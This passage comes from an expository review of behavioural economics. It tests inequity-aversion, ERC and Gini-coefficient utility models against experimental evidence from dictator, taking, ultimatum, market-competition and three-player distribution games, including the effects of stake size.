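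Linear inequity aversion fits the first two types. If a token is worth *h* to the dictator and *p* to the recipient, passing it costs the dictator *h* and narrows the gap by *h* + *p*. The dictator therefore passes tokens until the payoffs are equal if β is above *h*/(*h* + *p*). This threshold is 1/4 when a token is worth three times as much to the recipient and 3/4 when it is worth three times as much to the dictator, so the 25 students who always equalised payoffs would need a β of at least 3/4.

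The third type doesn't fit any of the models. Once the payoffs are equal, passing another token lowers the dictator's payoff and creates new inequality, so in every model the equalising gift is the largest possible one. The average gift was sometimes larger than that:

| Tokens | Points if kept | Points if passed | Tokens passed at equality | Average passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 1 | 30 | 8.0 |
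| 60 | 2 | 1 | 40 | 12.7 |
| 60 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 14.6 |
| 60 | 1 | 2 | 20 | 19.4 |
| 40 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 12.8 |
| 40 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 14.8 |

People who passed everything raise the last two averages, and only the smaller group of 34 answered the final question. Engelmann and Strobel also point out that each student was paid both as a dictator and as somebody else's recipient, so even someone who cares about equality might have kept more if they expected others to be selfish.

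The group of 34 also answered questions designed to detect envy. In these, the division of tokens was fixed, and the student chose how much each token would be worth to both people, from 0 to 10 cents. With 10 tokens for the student and 130 for the other person, choosing 10 cents gave payoffs of $1 and $13. At *v* dollars per token, an inequity-averse student's utility is *v*(10 − 120α), so anyone with α above 1/12 should choose zero. The ERC player with *b* = 50 should also choose zero.

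Seven students reduced the value in this question, to 5 cents on average, and only one student ever chose zero. Most of the reductions across all five questions came when the student was behind, so some students probably did dislike being behind. Two also reduced the value when the payoffs were equal, which looks like error. But ultimatum responders usually reject offers below 20% of the pie, and here almost everyone accepted about 7%, perhaps partly because nobody had chosen to offer them so little.

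### Giving to someone who is not behind

In Andreoni and Miller's questions, a dictator who passed nothing always had more than the recipient, so a preference for equality could explain at least part of the giving. Cox and Sadiraj removed this reason to give. In their first experiment, both players had 10 dollars plus a 5-dollar show-up fee. The dictator could send any whole number of dollars up to 10, and the experimenters tripled the amount.

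A dictator who sends nothing leaves both players with 15 dollars. Sending 1 dollar changes the payoffs to 14 and 18, so the dictator has less money than before and less than the other player. Sending nothing is therefore best under inequity aversion, ERC and both Gini utilities, for every allowed parameter value. This is also true without the turn-up fee, because the players still start out equal.

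Yet 19 of the 30 dictators sent something. The average over all 30 was $3.60, which left dictators with $11.40 and recipients with $25.80. The experiment was double-blind, so the dictators weren't trying to impress the experimenter. The other 11 kept their money, as selfish people would, and Cox and Sadiraj conclude that they don't need inequality aversion to explain any of the choices. This conclusion may be slightly too strong, since the 11 could also have been inequality-averse, but there is no evidence in the data that they were.

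In an earlier double-blind experiment where gifts were not tripled, dictators gave an average of only 1 dollar to people who otherwise got nothing from the division. Cox and Sadiraj's dictators gave more than three times as much to people who were already as well off as they were. The natural explanation is that tripling made helping cheaper. Few of them can have been maximising the total, since that would have meant sending all 10 dollars. Engelmann and Strobel discuss a 2004 experiment by Cox with the same design, in which 63% of dictators gave something but only 13% sent everything.

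In a 2001 study by Kritikos and Bolle, which Engelmann and Strobel also review, people could take either 20 marks for themselves and 10 for the other person, or 10 for themselves and 40 for the other person. Fifty-eight percent chose the second option, which halved their own money and left them 30 marks behind.

Adding a term for efficiency, the sum of all payoffs, lets the equality models explain the gifts in Cox and Sadiraj's experiment, but only if the givers would also accept any ultimatum offer. Sending the first dollar costs the dictator 1, raises the total by 2 and opens a gap of 4. An inequity-averse dictator dislikes the gap, so to send the dollar they must value each extra dollar of the total at more than 1/2 + 2α. Someone who values the total that much would never reject an ultimatum offer, because rejection destroys the whole pie to remove a gap that is at most as large as the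 pie, and each dollar of the gap lowers their utility by only α.

Another possibility is that dictators see the experimenter as a third party and want to get as much of the experimenter's money as they can. Harrison and Johnson (2006) tested this by sending unclaimed money to a charity instead of back to the experimenter. Dictators then gave less to other participants, as the idea predicts. But Engelmann and Strobel note that the difference did not grow with the return on giving. It appeared even when each dollar sent was worth one dollar to the recipient, so that a gift took no extra money from the experimenter or the charity.

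### When the dictator can also take

In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007), both players received 5 dollars and the dictator received another 5. In the baseline, dictators could give away up to 5 dollars. In other versions they could also take 1 dollar, or up to 5 dollars, from the recipient. In the last version, the dictator earned 10 dollars and the recipient 5 by first sorting mail for a charity for half an hour.

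| Most the dictator could take | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 71% | $1.33 given |
| $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 given |
| $5 | 50 | 10% | $2.48 taken |
| $5, earned money | 47 | 6% | $1.00 taken |

This is a problem because in all of the models, utility rises as the dictator keeps more, reaches a single peak and then falls. A dictator who likes giving 1 dollar best in the baseline prefers payoffs of 9 and 6 to payoffs of 10 and 5, so keeping 11 or 12 must be worse still. A chance to take money should therefore make no difference, and 71% should have given in the next two rows, as in the baseline, apart from chance differences between the groups.

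A preference with two peaks could explain a jump from giving to taking. Someone might like both being generous and being rich, and find the compromises unattractive. But no fixed ranking of outcomes can explain a move from giving to doing nothing, because doing nothing was already possible in the baseline. List's averages imply that about 10 of the 46 dictators who could take a dollar did so, and that about 20 (43%) neither gave nor took, compared with 29% who gave nothing in the baseline. This increase could be chance, since the baseline had only 24 people, so the evidence against single-peaked functions is much stronger than the evidence against fixed preferences in general.

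List credits an earlier experiment by Bardsley (published in 2008) with the basic idea. As Engelmann and Strobel describe it, dictators began with 10 pounds and recipients with 5. In one game dictators could only give, and in another they could only take, up to 3 pounds. All of the equality models predict that anyone who gives in the first game will take nothing in the second. About 55% gave in the first game, but only about 15% took nothing in the second.

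Cox and Sadiraj's fourth experiment was the same as their first except that dictators could also take up to 5 dollars, with no multiplication of the amount taken. Of the 32 dictators, 22 took money, 18 of them the full 5 dollars, and only 3 gave any. A fixed preference can explain this change because the price differs between giving and taking. Someone who values the other person's dollar at half of their own would send a dollar if the other person got 3, and would also take a dollar if the other person lost only 1. Cox and Sadiraj propose a smooth altruistic utility function in which the same person sends 4 dollars in the first experiment and takes 5 in the fourth.

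Linear inequity aversion fits the fourth experiment surprisingly well if the other experiments are set aside. The 18 participants who took everything are consistent with a β below 1/2, and the 7 who left the payoffs equal are consistent with a β above it.

In his meta-analysis, Engel found no significant effect of the option to take, but Zhang and Ortmann (2014) challenged how he had coded it and found a substantial one. This effect is easily confused with an opposite result from what some researchers call the taking game, in which the recipient starts with the whole pie and the dictator decides how much to take. The possible final payoffs are the same as in an ordinary dictator game, and only the description and the starting point differ. Flage (2024), in *Taking games*, combined 39 experiments and found that dictators left recipients 35.5% of the pie in the taking game and 27.5% in the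 ordinary one. Many people apparently think that taking 7 dollars is worse than failing to give 7 dollars, a distinction that a function of final payoffs can't represent.

### What defenders of the models can reply

Engelmann and Strobel offer a partial defence against Bardsley's result. In each game, about 45% of dictators made the most selfish choice, so the selfish players were consistent. The inconsistency came mainly from people who made intermediate choices. Engelmann and Strobel suggest that these people compromise between selfishness and generosity within whatever range the experimenter offers.

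Some people may also value an exactly equal split for its own sake. Suppose an equal split is worth a fixed dollar amount to a dictator in List's experiment, and reducing inequality without eliminating it is worth nothing to them. Compared with the most selfish choice, an equal split costs this dictator $2.50 in the baseline, $3.50 if they can take a dollar, and $7.50 if they can take five. If they value an equal split at $3, they would split equally in the baseline and take money in the other two versions, without any change in preferences. Engelmann and Strobel find some support for this in one of Bardsley's experiments, where the option to take mainly reduced the number of equal splits. Valuing an equal split does not explain why people stop making small gifts.

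A more general reply is that the available choices affect what people think is fair. List offers an explanation of this sort. In the ordinary game, giving nothing is the most selfish thing a dictator can do, and the experimenter has just handed the dictator some money and asked whether they would like to share it. When dictators can also take money, giving nothing looks fairly decent. On this view, many dictators in the baseline game gave because they did not want to seem entirely selfish, even to themselves, and the recipient's payoff had little to do with it.

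The results with earned money are hard to explain by simple selfishness or a simple preference for equality. Two thirds of the dictators neither gave nor took, which left the payoffs at $10 and $5. Both players had done the same work, so a dictator who wanted equal pay for equal work would have given $2.50. A dictator who wanted only money would have taken $5. Most of them seem to have thought that people should keep what the experimenter had paid them.

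The dictator game is more sensitive to anonymity and similar details than the ultimatum game, where a player's concerns about strategy or reciprocity may swamp such effects. Defenders of the models can therefore also argue that the dictator game is a poor test of them. But Bolton and Ockenfels listed it among the games that ERC explains, and used the dictator's choice as one of their two measures of a person's preferences. If a one-dollar change in the options can halve the number of givers, that choice depends on the options offered as well as on the person's preferences.

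Breitmoser and Vorjohann (2018), in *Welfare-Based Altruism*, keep a stable utility function but let people judge payoffs against a reference point, roughly what each player has or expects. The dictator values the recipient's gains and losses as the recipient would. These valuations are S-shaped and steepest around the reference point, so the dictator's utility can have more than one peak and a giver may switch to taking. The reference points are extra parameters that make the theory more flexible, so its usefulness depends largely on whether the same ones work across experiments.

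Their theory also covers people who give when they have to play but would pay to avoid playing. In some experiments, dictators could leave the game with slightly less than the whole pie, and the recipient would get nothing and never hear of the game. Breitmoser and Vorjohann report that around half of dictators leave when they can, especially those who would otherwise have given a lot. An equality model can't explain this, because anyone who leaves with 9 dollars out of 10 could have stayed, kept the same 9 dollars and given the recipient 1.

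## Ultimatum games: offers, rejections and the size of the stakes

A responder's rejection threshold is the share *s* at which accepting an offer has the same utility as (0, 0), the result of rejecting it. For offers below half of a pie of size *c*, the Gini coefficient is 1/2 − *s*, and accepting is worth

- ERC example function: *acs* − (*b*/2)(1/2 − *s*)²
- inequity aversion: *c*[*s* − α(1 − 2*s*)]
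- subtracted Gini: *cs* − *k*(1/2 − *s*)
- multiplied Gini: *cs*[1 − *λ*(1/2 − *s*)].

If two players with nothing count as equal, rejecting is worth 0 in all four. Setting each expression to zero gives these thresholds:

- ERC example function: 1/2 + *r* − √(*r* + *r*²), where *r* = *ac*/*b*
- inequity aversion: α/(1 + 2α)
- subtracted Gini: (*k*/2)/(*c* + *k*)
- multiplied Gini: 1/2 − 1/*λ*, or zero if *λ* is 2 or less.

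The pie appears in the ERC and subtracted Gini thresholds but not in the other two. In dollars, the smallest acceptable offers are:

| Responder | Pie of 10 | Pie of 100 | Pie of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERC, *a* = 1, *b* = 50 | 2.10 | 5.05 | 6.10 |
| Inequity aversion, α = 1/3 | 2.00 | 20.00 | 200.00 |
| Subtracted Gini, *k* = 15 | 3.00 | 6.52 | 7.39 |
| Multiplied Gini, *λ* = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
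| Multiplied Gini, *λ* = 4 | 2.50 | 25.00 | 250.00 |

The ERC responder's threshold falls from 21% of a 10-dollar pie to 5% of a 100-dollar pie. The penalty for inequality can never exceed *b*/8, or 6.25 dollars, so this responder would accept 7 dollars however large the pie. The subtracted Gini responder has a similar limit of *k*/2, or 7.50 dollars.

The threshold in the subtracted Gini form also depends on the coefficient assigned to (0, 0). If that coefficient is *G*₀, the threshold becomes *k*(1/2 − *G*₀)/(*c* + *k*), which is zero when *G*₀ is 1/2, the maximum for two people. The model then predicts no rejections, as ERC does when the own share at (0, 0) is set to zero. The choice of *G*₀ doesn't affect the multiplied form, where a payoff of zero gives a utility of zero whatever the coefficient is.

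The multiplied form has a worse problem. A dictator who gives away some of the pie but less than half has a *λ* between 2/3 and 2. A responder with such a *λ* accepts every positive offer, because inequality reduces the value of their money but never below zero. To reject 2 dollars out of 10, a responder needs a *λ* above 3.3, but would then split equally as a dictator and burn some of their own money if they were far enough ahead. An ERC player can give away 3 dollars as a dictator and still reject 2 as a responder. Inequity aversion allows any combination of gifts and rejections, because α governs rejections and β governs gifts.

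### The proposer's best offer

If proposers knew the responder's α, an inequity-averse proposer with β above 1/2 would offer half, and one with β below 1/2 would offer the responder's acceptance threshold. Real proposers don't know α, so let *p*(*s*) be the probability that the responder accepts a share *s*. Rejection gives the proposer a utility of 0, so the best offer maximises *p*(*s*) times the proposer's utility from the accepted split.

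Fehr and Schmidt derive *p*(*s*) from the distribution of α. For an offer *s* below half, it is the proportion of responders whose α is below *s*/(1 − 2*s*). Responders accept an offer of 20% if their α is at most 1/3, an offer of 30% if it is at most 3/4, and an offer of 40% if it is at most 2.

For example, suppose that 40% of responders have an α of 0, 30% have 1/3, 20% have 3/4 and 10% have 2, and that they accept when indifferent. Three proposers with a pie of 10 then expect the following utilities:

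| Offer | Responders who accept | Selfish proposer | Inequity aversion, β = 0.4 | ERC, *a* = 1, *b* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 4.00 | 2.40 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 70% | 5.60 | 3.92 | 4.03 |
| 3 | 90% | 6.30 | 4.86 | 5.40 |
| 4 | 100% | 6.00 | 5.20 | 5.75 |
| 5 | 100% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The selfish proposer offers 3 and accepts a 10% risk of rejection. The other two offer 4. As dictators, the three would have given 0, 0 and 3.

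An inequity-averse proposer with a mild dislike of being ahead (β = 0.4) would give nothing as a dictator, but offers more in the ultimatum game than a selfish proposer would. While the proposer is ahead, keeping another dollar adds only 1 − 2β = 0.2 to utility, whereas a rejection reduces it by about 5, so a low offer is less worth the risk.

ERC proposers offer more than they would give as dictators because, at the split they would choose as dictators, giving slightly more barely lowers their utility. The higher offer is worth making if it makes even a few more responders accept. No proposer in these models offers less than they would give as a dictator, and only those who would already split equally have no reason to offer more.

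Players offer much more in ultimatum games than in dictator games. Karagözoğlu and Urhan (2016), in *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games*, report that when Forsythe and colleagues had players divide 5 real dollars, 65% of ultimatum proposers offered half or more, against 21% of dictators. With 10 dollars, the figures were 75% and 21%. In *Economic Games on the Internet*, replacing imaginary stakes with a real dollar cut the average dictator gift from 43.8% to 33.2%, but slightly raised the average ultimatum offer, from 46.1% to 49.7%.

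Selfish proposers would make equal offers out of fear of rejection only if they were rather pessimistic. Offering 5 out of 10 earns more on average than offering 4 if more than a sixth of responders reject 4. In most experiments responders almost always accept 40%, but proposers don't know that. In *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population using Experimental Decisions*, Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008) had a representative sample of Dutch people divide 10 euros, and asked proposers how many people out of 100 would accept each possible offer. The average answers differed substantially from the true acceptance rates, and a model that used each proposer's own beliefs predicted offers better than one that assumed correct beliefs.

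### Ten dollars, a month's spending and a year's income

Inequity aversion and the multiplied Gini form predict that offers and the smallest offers responders accept stay the same percentage of the pie as it grows. Under ERC and the subtracted Gini form, responders should accept smaller percentages as the pie grows, and proposers who foresee this should offer smaller percentages. Karagözoğlu and Urhan write that ERC predicts rejections will disappear at high stakes.

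Early experiments found that the size of the stakes had little effect. According to the same survey, Camerer compared pies of $12 and $120 in 1990 and found average offers of 39% and 38%. The lowest acceptable offers were 21% and 15%, which did not differ significantly. For the ERC player with *a* = 1 and *b* = 50, the lowest acceptable offer would have fallen from 19% to 4%.

To raise the stakes further, researchers ran experiments in countries where their budgets bought more. Cameron (1999), in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, ran the game with Indonesian students. The largest pie was 200,000 rupiah, or about 93 dollars, three times what the average participant spent in a month. Everyone first played for 5,000 rupiah and then, with a new partner, for 5,000, 40,000 or 200,000. The group that stayed at 5,000 controlled for the effect of experience.

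The three groups' average offers in the second round were 40%, 45% and 42%, so proposers did not become stingier. For the same percentage offer, responders at 200,000 rupiah seemed about 17 percentage points more likely to accept than responders in the group that stayed at 5,000. The evidence is fairly weak, since a test comparing all three groups found no significant difference. One responder rejected 41,000 rupiah, about 20% of the pie and roughly that person's spending for a month. An ERC player whose threshold was 21% at 5,000 rupiah would have accepted anything above 1.5% at 200,000.

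Slonim and Roth (1998), in *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games*, got clearer results in Slovakia by having people play ten rounds, each against a different opponent. The sum to be divided was worth about 2.5, 12.5 or 62.5 hours of wages.

| Pie (Slovak crowns) | Rejected, all offers | Rejected, offers below half |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| 300 | 12.1% | 16.0% |
| 1,500 | 8.8% | 13.6% |

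Slonim and Roth detected no effect of the stakes in the first round alone. They attribute the effect they found across all rounds to having many more observations, including hundreds of slightly unequal offers that responders rejected a little less often when the pie was larger. This may explain why earlier, smaller experiments found no effect. But the effect is much smaller than in the ERC example function, where a 25-fold increase in the pie lowers a rejection threshold of 21% to about 2%.

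*Stakes matter in ultimatum games* (2011) reports the experiment with the highest stakes, run in northeast India with pies from 20 to 20,000 rupees. The largest pie, about 410 dollars, was a little more than an average year's income in the area, according to *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?*. The experimenters also told proposers that the rational decision was to make the lowest possible positive offer. After this advice, almost all offers were below 30%, so responders had many more chances than usual to reject a low offer. They rejected low offers less often as the pie grew, and the rejection rate approached zero at the highest stakes.

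This is strong evidence against a fixed α. A responder who refuses 20% of 20 rupees gives up 4 rupees, while one who refuses 20% of 20,000 gives up more than two months' income. People are unlikely to treat these choices alike. The message to proposers makes their low offers hard to interpret, but it doesn't easily explain why responders became more accepting as the pie grew, because proposers heard it at every stake.

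Hypothetical questions allow even larger pies. Karagözoğlu and Urhan describe a 1995 study by Straub and Murnighan in which the average lowest acceptable offer was about 20% for pies of 10 to 100 dollars, 16.6% for an imaginary 1,000 dollars and 10.5% for an imaginary million. Cameron's responders rejected far more offers when the money was imaginary, so few people would probably turn down 100,000 real dollars. Taken at face value, though, the answers fit the ERC formula, with its squared penalty for inequality, only if 105,000 dollars is worth just 1.7 times or so as much to the typical respondent as 20 dollars.

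The evidence on responders therefore lies between the two predictions. Thresholds fall as a percentage of the pie as it grows, which inequity aversion can't explain because it predicts a constant percentage, but they fall slowly until the sums are life-changing. Karagözoğlu and Urhan suggest letting α and β vary with the stakes. This would fit the data, but the model couldn't predict the threshold for a new pie size until someone had tested that size. A less arbitrary option is to let the dislike of being behind grow more slowly than the gap. Then a tenfold increase in the pie raises the value of the same percentage offer tenfold but the penalty by less, so the threshold falls gradually. Bellemare and colleagues found this pattern of dislike in their Dutch data, although they used only one pie size.

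Proposers' offers, as a share of the pie, have hardly changed with the stakes. Larney and colleagues combined 13 comparisons of ultimatum offers at low and high stakes and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations. The larger pie was typically ten times the smaller one. For dictators, the difference was 0.14, small but distinguishable from zero. If responders accept lower percentages at high stakes, why don't proposers offer them?

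Cameron's explanation is that a responder knows exactly what rejecting an offer would cost, whereas a proposer who lowers an offer risks a larger sum when the pie is larger, and so may become more cautious. Slonim and Roth's results suggest that proposers also need time to learn how responders behave. Their proposers saw only the results of their own games, and at higher stakes they slowly reduced their offers over the ten rounds. Most other experiments are too short for proposers to learn this.

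### When only the proposer knows the pie

A responder who doesn't know the size of the pie can't calculate the gap between the payoffs or their own share. Suppose the pie is either 2 or 10 dollars and the proposer offers 1, which is half of the small pie but only a tenth of the large one. If *q* is the probability that the pie is large, an inequity-averse responder with an α of 1/3 expects a utility of 1 − (8/3)*q* from accepting, and accepts if *q* is at most 3/8. A selfish proposer with 10 dollars can then offer 1 and have it accepted, because the responder can't distinguish the offer from an equal split of 2 dollars.

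Straub and Murnighan asked 45 people for the lowest offer they would accept, with and without telling them the size of the pie. Eleven would accept one cent when they knew that the pie was 10 dollars, compared with 29 when they didn't know its size.

The kind of uncertainty in the example can't fully explain the second number. A responder with an α of 1/3 would accept one cent only if the expected pie were at most 5 cents, and surely few participants thought that researchers had invited them to divide 5 cents. Some people apparently ignore an inequality they can't see rather than estimate it. That would also fit the suggestion from the first ultimatum experiment that unfairness matters most when it is obvious.

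Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Social comparisons in ultimatum bargaining*, found that both offers and rejections increased when responders knew the size of the pie. All the equality models would predict this, since a responder who knows the pie can recognise a low share. But offers and rejections increased by similar amounts when responders learned the average offer from other proposers.

The models have trouble explaining that second result. Knowing the average offer doesn't change anyone's payoff, so it shouldn't affect responders who compare themselves only with their own proposer. If they also compare themselves with other responders, the result is even harder to explain. Someone with an offer of 3 who learns that others are getting 4 is 1 dollar behind them after accepting and 4 dollars behind after rejecting, so inequity aversion gives them an extra reason to accept. Bohnet and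 Zeckhauser conclude that people dislike departures from a norm of equity rather than differences in income as such. Responders presumably infer the norm from the average offer.

### Chips worth different amounts to the two players

Equality is also ambiguous when the players divide chips that they exchange for money at different rates. If a chip is worth 3 dollars to the proposer and 1 dollar to the responder, an equal division of the chips gives the proposer three times as much money, and equal earnings require giving the responder three quarters of the chips. All the models here count money. If a chip is worth *h* to the proposer and *r* to the responder, the inequity-averse responder's threshold, as a share of the chips, is

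α*h*/[*r* + α(*h* + *r*)].

For an α of 1/3, this threshold is 20% when the rates are equal, 43% when chips are worth three times as much to the proposer, and 8% when they are worth three times as much to the responder. A responder who cared about the number of chips would have the same threshold in all three cases.

The second game in the 1982 ultimatum paper had unequal values of this kind, since white chips were worth 2 to the first player and 1 to the second. Suppose the first player puts the black and white chips in separate bundles. If the second player takes the black chips, the first earns 18 and the second earns 10. If the second player takes the white chips, the first earns 10 and the second earns 9.

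Punishing costs the second player 1 and takes 8 from the first player. An inequity-averse second player takes the white chips if 9 − α is greater than 10 − 8α, that is, if α is above 1/7. Anyone who would refuse 2 dollars out of 10 in an ordinary ultimatum game easily meets this condition. A multiplied Gini player with a *λ* above about 0.84 also punishes. The same player would accept every positive ultimatum offer, because rejecting one leaves both players with nothing, whereas punishing here does not. The ERC player with *a* = 1 and *b* = 50 takes the black chips, because the white chips would raise their share of the total only from 36% to 47%, and ERC puts little weight on deviations of this size.

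The first player could avoid the problem by moving three white chips to the black bundle. The second player would then take that bundle, and the earnings would be 12 and 13. But the total would fall from 28 to 25, because white chips are worth more to the first player. Güth and Kocher say the game was meant to explore whether people care only about equality or also care about efficiency.

The self-interested prediction was more accurate in this game than in the ultimatum game, which is hard to reconcile with inequity aversion because punishment cost so little. Besides the difficulty of the arithmetic, Van Damme and colleagues suggest that people know dividing and choosing from ordinary life and may accept the results more readily. A utility function that depends only on final payoffs cannot account for either explanation.

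### Competition between proposers or responders

People who split fairly evenly in the ultimatum game accept extremely uneven results when several of them compete for one partner. To see why inequity aversion doesn't prevent this, take two competitors, one partner and a pie of 10. The competitor who makes the deal gets *w*, which is at most 5, the partner gets 10 − *w* and the other competitor gets nothing. With three players, the competitors' utilities are

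- winner: *w* − (α/2)(10 − 2*w*) − (β/2)*w*
- loser: −(α/2) × 10 = −5α.

The loser's utility doesn't depend on the price, because the other two always have 10 dollars between them. Subtracting it from the winner's gives an advantage of

*w*(1 + α − β/2).

This is positive for any *w* above zero, however much the competitors dislike inequality. It also increases with α, so envious people should compete harder than selfish ones. They can't stop somebody from being far ahead of them, but winning reduces the gap and puts one person behind them.

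With a Gini utility, the reason is even simpler. Someone gets *w*, someone gets 10 − *w* and someone gets nothing whichever competitor wins, so the coefficient is the same and only the player's own money is at stake. (In the multiplied form this holds as long as *λ* is below 1.5, so that inequality can't make a positive payoff worth less than nothing.)

Competing proposers therefore outbid each other, much as the ERC sellers undercut each other. If all nine proposers in the 1991 experiment by Roth and colleagues offer the same amount, each has a one-in-nine chance of winning, but one who adds a cent is certain to win. This incentive disappears only when the responder gets the whole pie. Fehr and Schmidt prove that the result holds for every allowed combination of α and β, even if the proposers know nothing about each other's preferences.

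In the ultimatum game, responders in the United States and Slovenia rejected significantly more offers than those in Japan and Israel, but the price in the competitive market game reached the same extreme in all four countries. Slonim and Roth also ran the market game in Slovakia, where the price quickly reached that extreme at all three stakes. Preferences that differ between places, and thresholds that vary with the size of the pie, can matter a great deal in the two-player game without affecting the market price.

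Competition between responders is less clear-cut. As under ERC, rejecting a low offer is pointless if another responder accepts it, but makes everyone equal if nobody does. A responder who expects the others to reject compares the utility of accepting with the 0 from rejecting, and rejects if the offer *w* is below 5α/(1 + α − β/2). For α = 1 and β = 0.5, this threshold is 2.86 dollars, compared with 3.33 in the two-player game.

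A group of such responders could therefore reject any offer below 2.86 dollars if each expected the others to do the same. Fehr and Schmidt show that the highest offer responders can enforce falls as the group grows. With the same α and β, it is 2 dollars for five responders and 1.33 dollars for ten. This maximum depends only on the responder with the lowest threshold, so one responder with an α of 0 reduces it to zero.

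The proposer also has less reason to be generous. With one responder, a proposer wants an equal split if β is above 1/2. With two responders, β must be above 2/3, because giving a dollar to one responder narrows the proposer's lead over that responder by 2 dollars but over the other by only 1.

In the 1997 experiment by Güth, Marchand and Rullière, the pie was 50 French francs and responders set their acceptance thresholds before seeing the offer. By the last round, offers had dropped to an average of 15% of the pie, with none reaching 25%, and the average threshold was under 5%. Proposers never learned the thresholds, which may be why their offers were still well above those levels. Fehr and Schmidt think both offers and thresholds would have fallen further.

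They also propose a rule change that should reverse the effect of competition. The responder can choose any of the proposers' offers, but the chosen proposer can then withdraw, leaving everyone with nothing. This makes no difference to selfish players or altruists, because neither would destroy the pie. But a proposer with α = 1 and β = 0.5 in a group of three would withdraw rather than keep less than 2.86. A responder who suspects this may prefer a moderate offer to a very generous one, so proposers no longer gain by outbidding each other.

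For the same reason, Fehr and Schmidt expect fairness to matter more in labour markets than in most markets for goods. A worker who has accepted a low wage can still retaliate by working less hard, while a customer who has paid a high price has no similar option.

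## Games with three or more players

With two players, a player's own payoff and the total payoff determine the other player's payoff, so all of the models use the same two numbers. Experimenters can distinguish particular versions of the models by changing the stakes or the price of giving, but a defender can often make a model fit the results by changing the shape of its penalty. This is much harder with three players, because one player's payoff and share can stay the same while the other payoffs change. Under ERC, for example, the first player is indifferent between (4, 4, 4) and (4, 8, 0), whatever the shape of the utility function.

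Three-player games also help to separate equality from the rival motives of efficiency (a preference for a larger total) and maximin (a concern for the worst-off player). In a two-player dictator game, a gift to someone poorer both narrows the gap and helps the worst-off player.

The Gini coefficient has a simple form with three players. The gap from poorest to middle and the gap from middle to richest add up to the gap from poorest to richest, so the sum of all three gaps is twice the last one:

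*G* = 2 × (highest payoff − lowest payoff) / 3*c*.

### A powerless third person

In 1998 Güth and van Damme added a third person to the ultimatum game. The proposer divides the money among all three, the responder accepts or rejects the division for everyone, and the third person makes no decision.

Suppose three players divide 12 dollars, and all get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. The ERC responder with *a* = 1 and *b* = 50, whose penalty now depends on how far their share is from one third, accepts anything above about 1.28 dollars, whatever the third person gets. A selfish proposer therefore gives the third person nothing. Even an ERC proposer who wants to give money away has no reason to favor the third person over the responder, and has a reason to favor the responder, because only the responder can reject the offer.

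An inequity-averse responder does care about the third person. If the responder gets *r*, the third person gets *t*, and the proposer has the most and the third person the least, the responder's utility is

*U* = (1 + α − β/2)*r* + (α + β)*t*/2 − 6α.

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the responder demands at least 3.43 dollars when the third person gets nothing and at least 3 dollars when the third person gets 1 dollar. With α = 1/3 and β = 0, the minimum demand falls only from 1.50 to 1.38 dollars, a difference that would be hard to detect in an experiment.

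*Sharing with the Powerless Third* (Schwaninger, 2021) reports that players mostly agreed on an equal three-way split in the early rounds. Later, proposers learned to use their first-mover power, responders cared mainly about their own share, and the third player ended up with very little. Bolton and Ockenfels (1998) analysed the game with ERC in *Strategy and Equity*. The results fit the model well because people guarded their own share and cared little about how the others divided the rest.

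This evidence against inequity aversion is weaker than it looks. Engelmann and Strobel (2001), in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, point out that the results contradict Fehr and Schmidt's model only if α and β are high. With the lower values above, an inequity-averse responder would also largely disregard the third person.

### When a rejection pays the third person

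Kagel and Wolfe changed the game so that after a rejection, the third person gets a payment and the proposer and the responder get nothing. Suppose the proposer suggests keeping 8 dollars and giving 2 to each of the others, and the third person gets *P* after a rejection.

In the ERC model, a responder facing any positive *P* accepts the 2 dollars, and would accept even one cent, because a rejection would leave the responder with no money and a share of zero, the worst outcome in the model. When *P* is zero, a rejection leaves all three players with nothing, which the model treats by convention as an equal share for each.

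An inequity-averse responder gets a utility of 2 − 3α from accepting and −α*P*/2 from rejecting. At α = 1, rejecting is better only if *P* is below 2 dollars. Both models therefore predict that paying the third person will reduce rejections, but ERC predicts a drop as soon as the payment is above zero, while inequity aversion predicts a gradual drop as the payment rises.

Charness and Rabin report in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* that the responders were largely insensitive to the third person's payment. This counts against ERC because the third person's payment changes the responder's own share, whereas in the Güth and van Damme game a responder's indifference to the third person supported ERC. Charness and Rabin conclude that responders in both games weren't trying to reduce inequality, however it is measured. In Kagel and Wolfe's second experiment, responders rejected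 offers even when this left the innocent third person with a low payoff. Charness and Rabin admit that this is also awkward for theories in which people want to help the worst-off, and the only explanation they see is a strong wish to punish the proposer.

### Dividing money between a richer and a poorer person

Engelmann and Strobel used games without a proposer, so participants had nobody to punish. Economics students in Berlin chose among three ways of paying a group of three. Everyone chose as if they were person 2, and a random draw later assigned the roles and determined whose choices counted. In most of the games, person 2 received the same payoff under all three options, so participants could follow their principles without losing money.

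Thirty students played each of the games below. Payoffs are in German marks and are listed in order for persons 1, 2 and 3. The percentage who chose each option is in brackets.

| Game | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax 1 | 17, 10, 9 (87%) | 18, 10, 5 (7%) | 19, 10, 1 (7%) |
| Tax 2 | 21, 12, 3 (40%) | 17, 12, 4 (17%) | 13, 12, 5 (43%) |
| Envy | 16, 8, 5 (70%) | 13, 8, 3 (27%) | 10, 8, 1 (3%) |
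| Rich | 11, 12, 2 (27%) | 8, 12, 3 (20%) | 5, 12, 4 (53%) |
| Poor | 14, 4, 5 (60%) | 11, 4, 6 (7%) | 8, 4, 7 (33%) |

Engelmann and Strobel designed the tax games to test ERC against inequity aversion. A middle earner decides how much to take from the rich person for the poor one. An inequity-averse chooser wants redistribution because it brings both of the others' payoffs closer to their own. An ERC chooser only wants a one-third share of the total, which in these games means taking from the poor person and giving to the rich one. Redistribution raises the total in Tax 1 and lowers it in Tax 2, to balance any effect of efficiency across the two games.

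Only 7% chose the ERC option in Tax 1, but 40% chose it in Tax 2, where it also had the largest total payoff. An earlier pair of tax games with 68 students each gave nearly the same results. Of the 18 students in those earlier games who mentioned fairness when explaining their choice, 17 had chosen the option that inequity aversion predicts.

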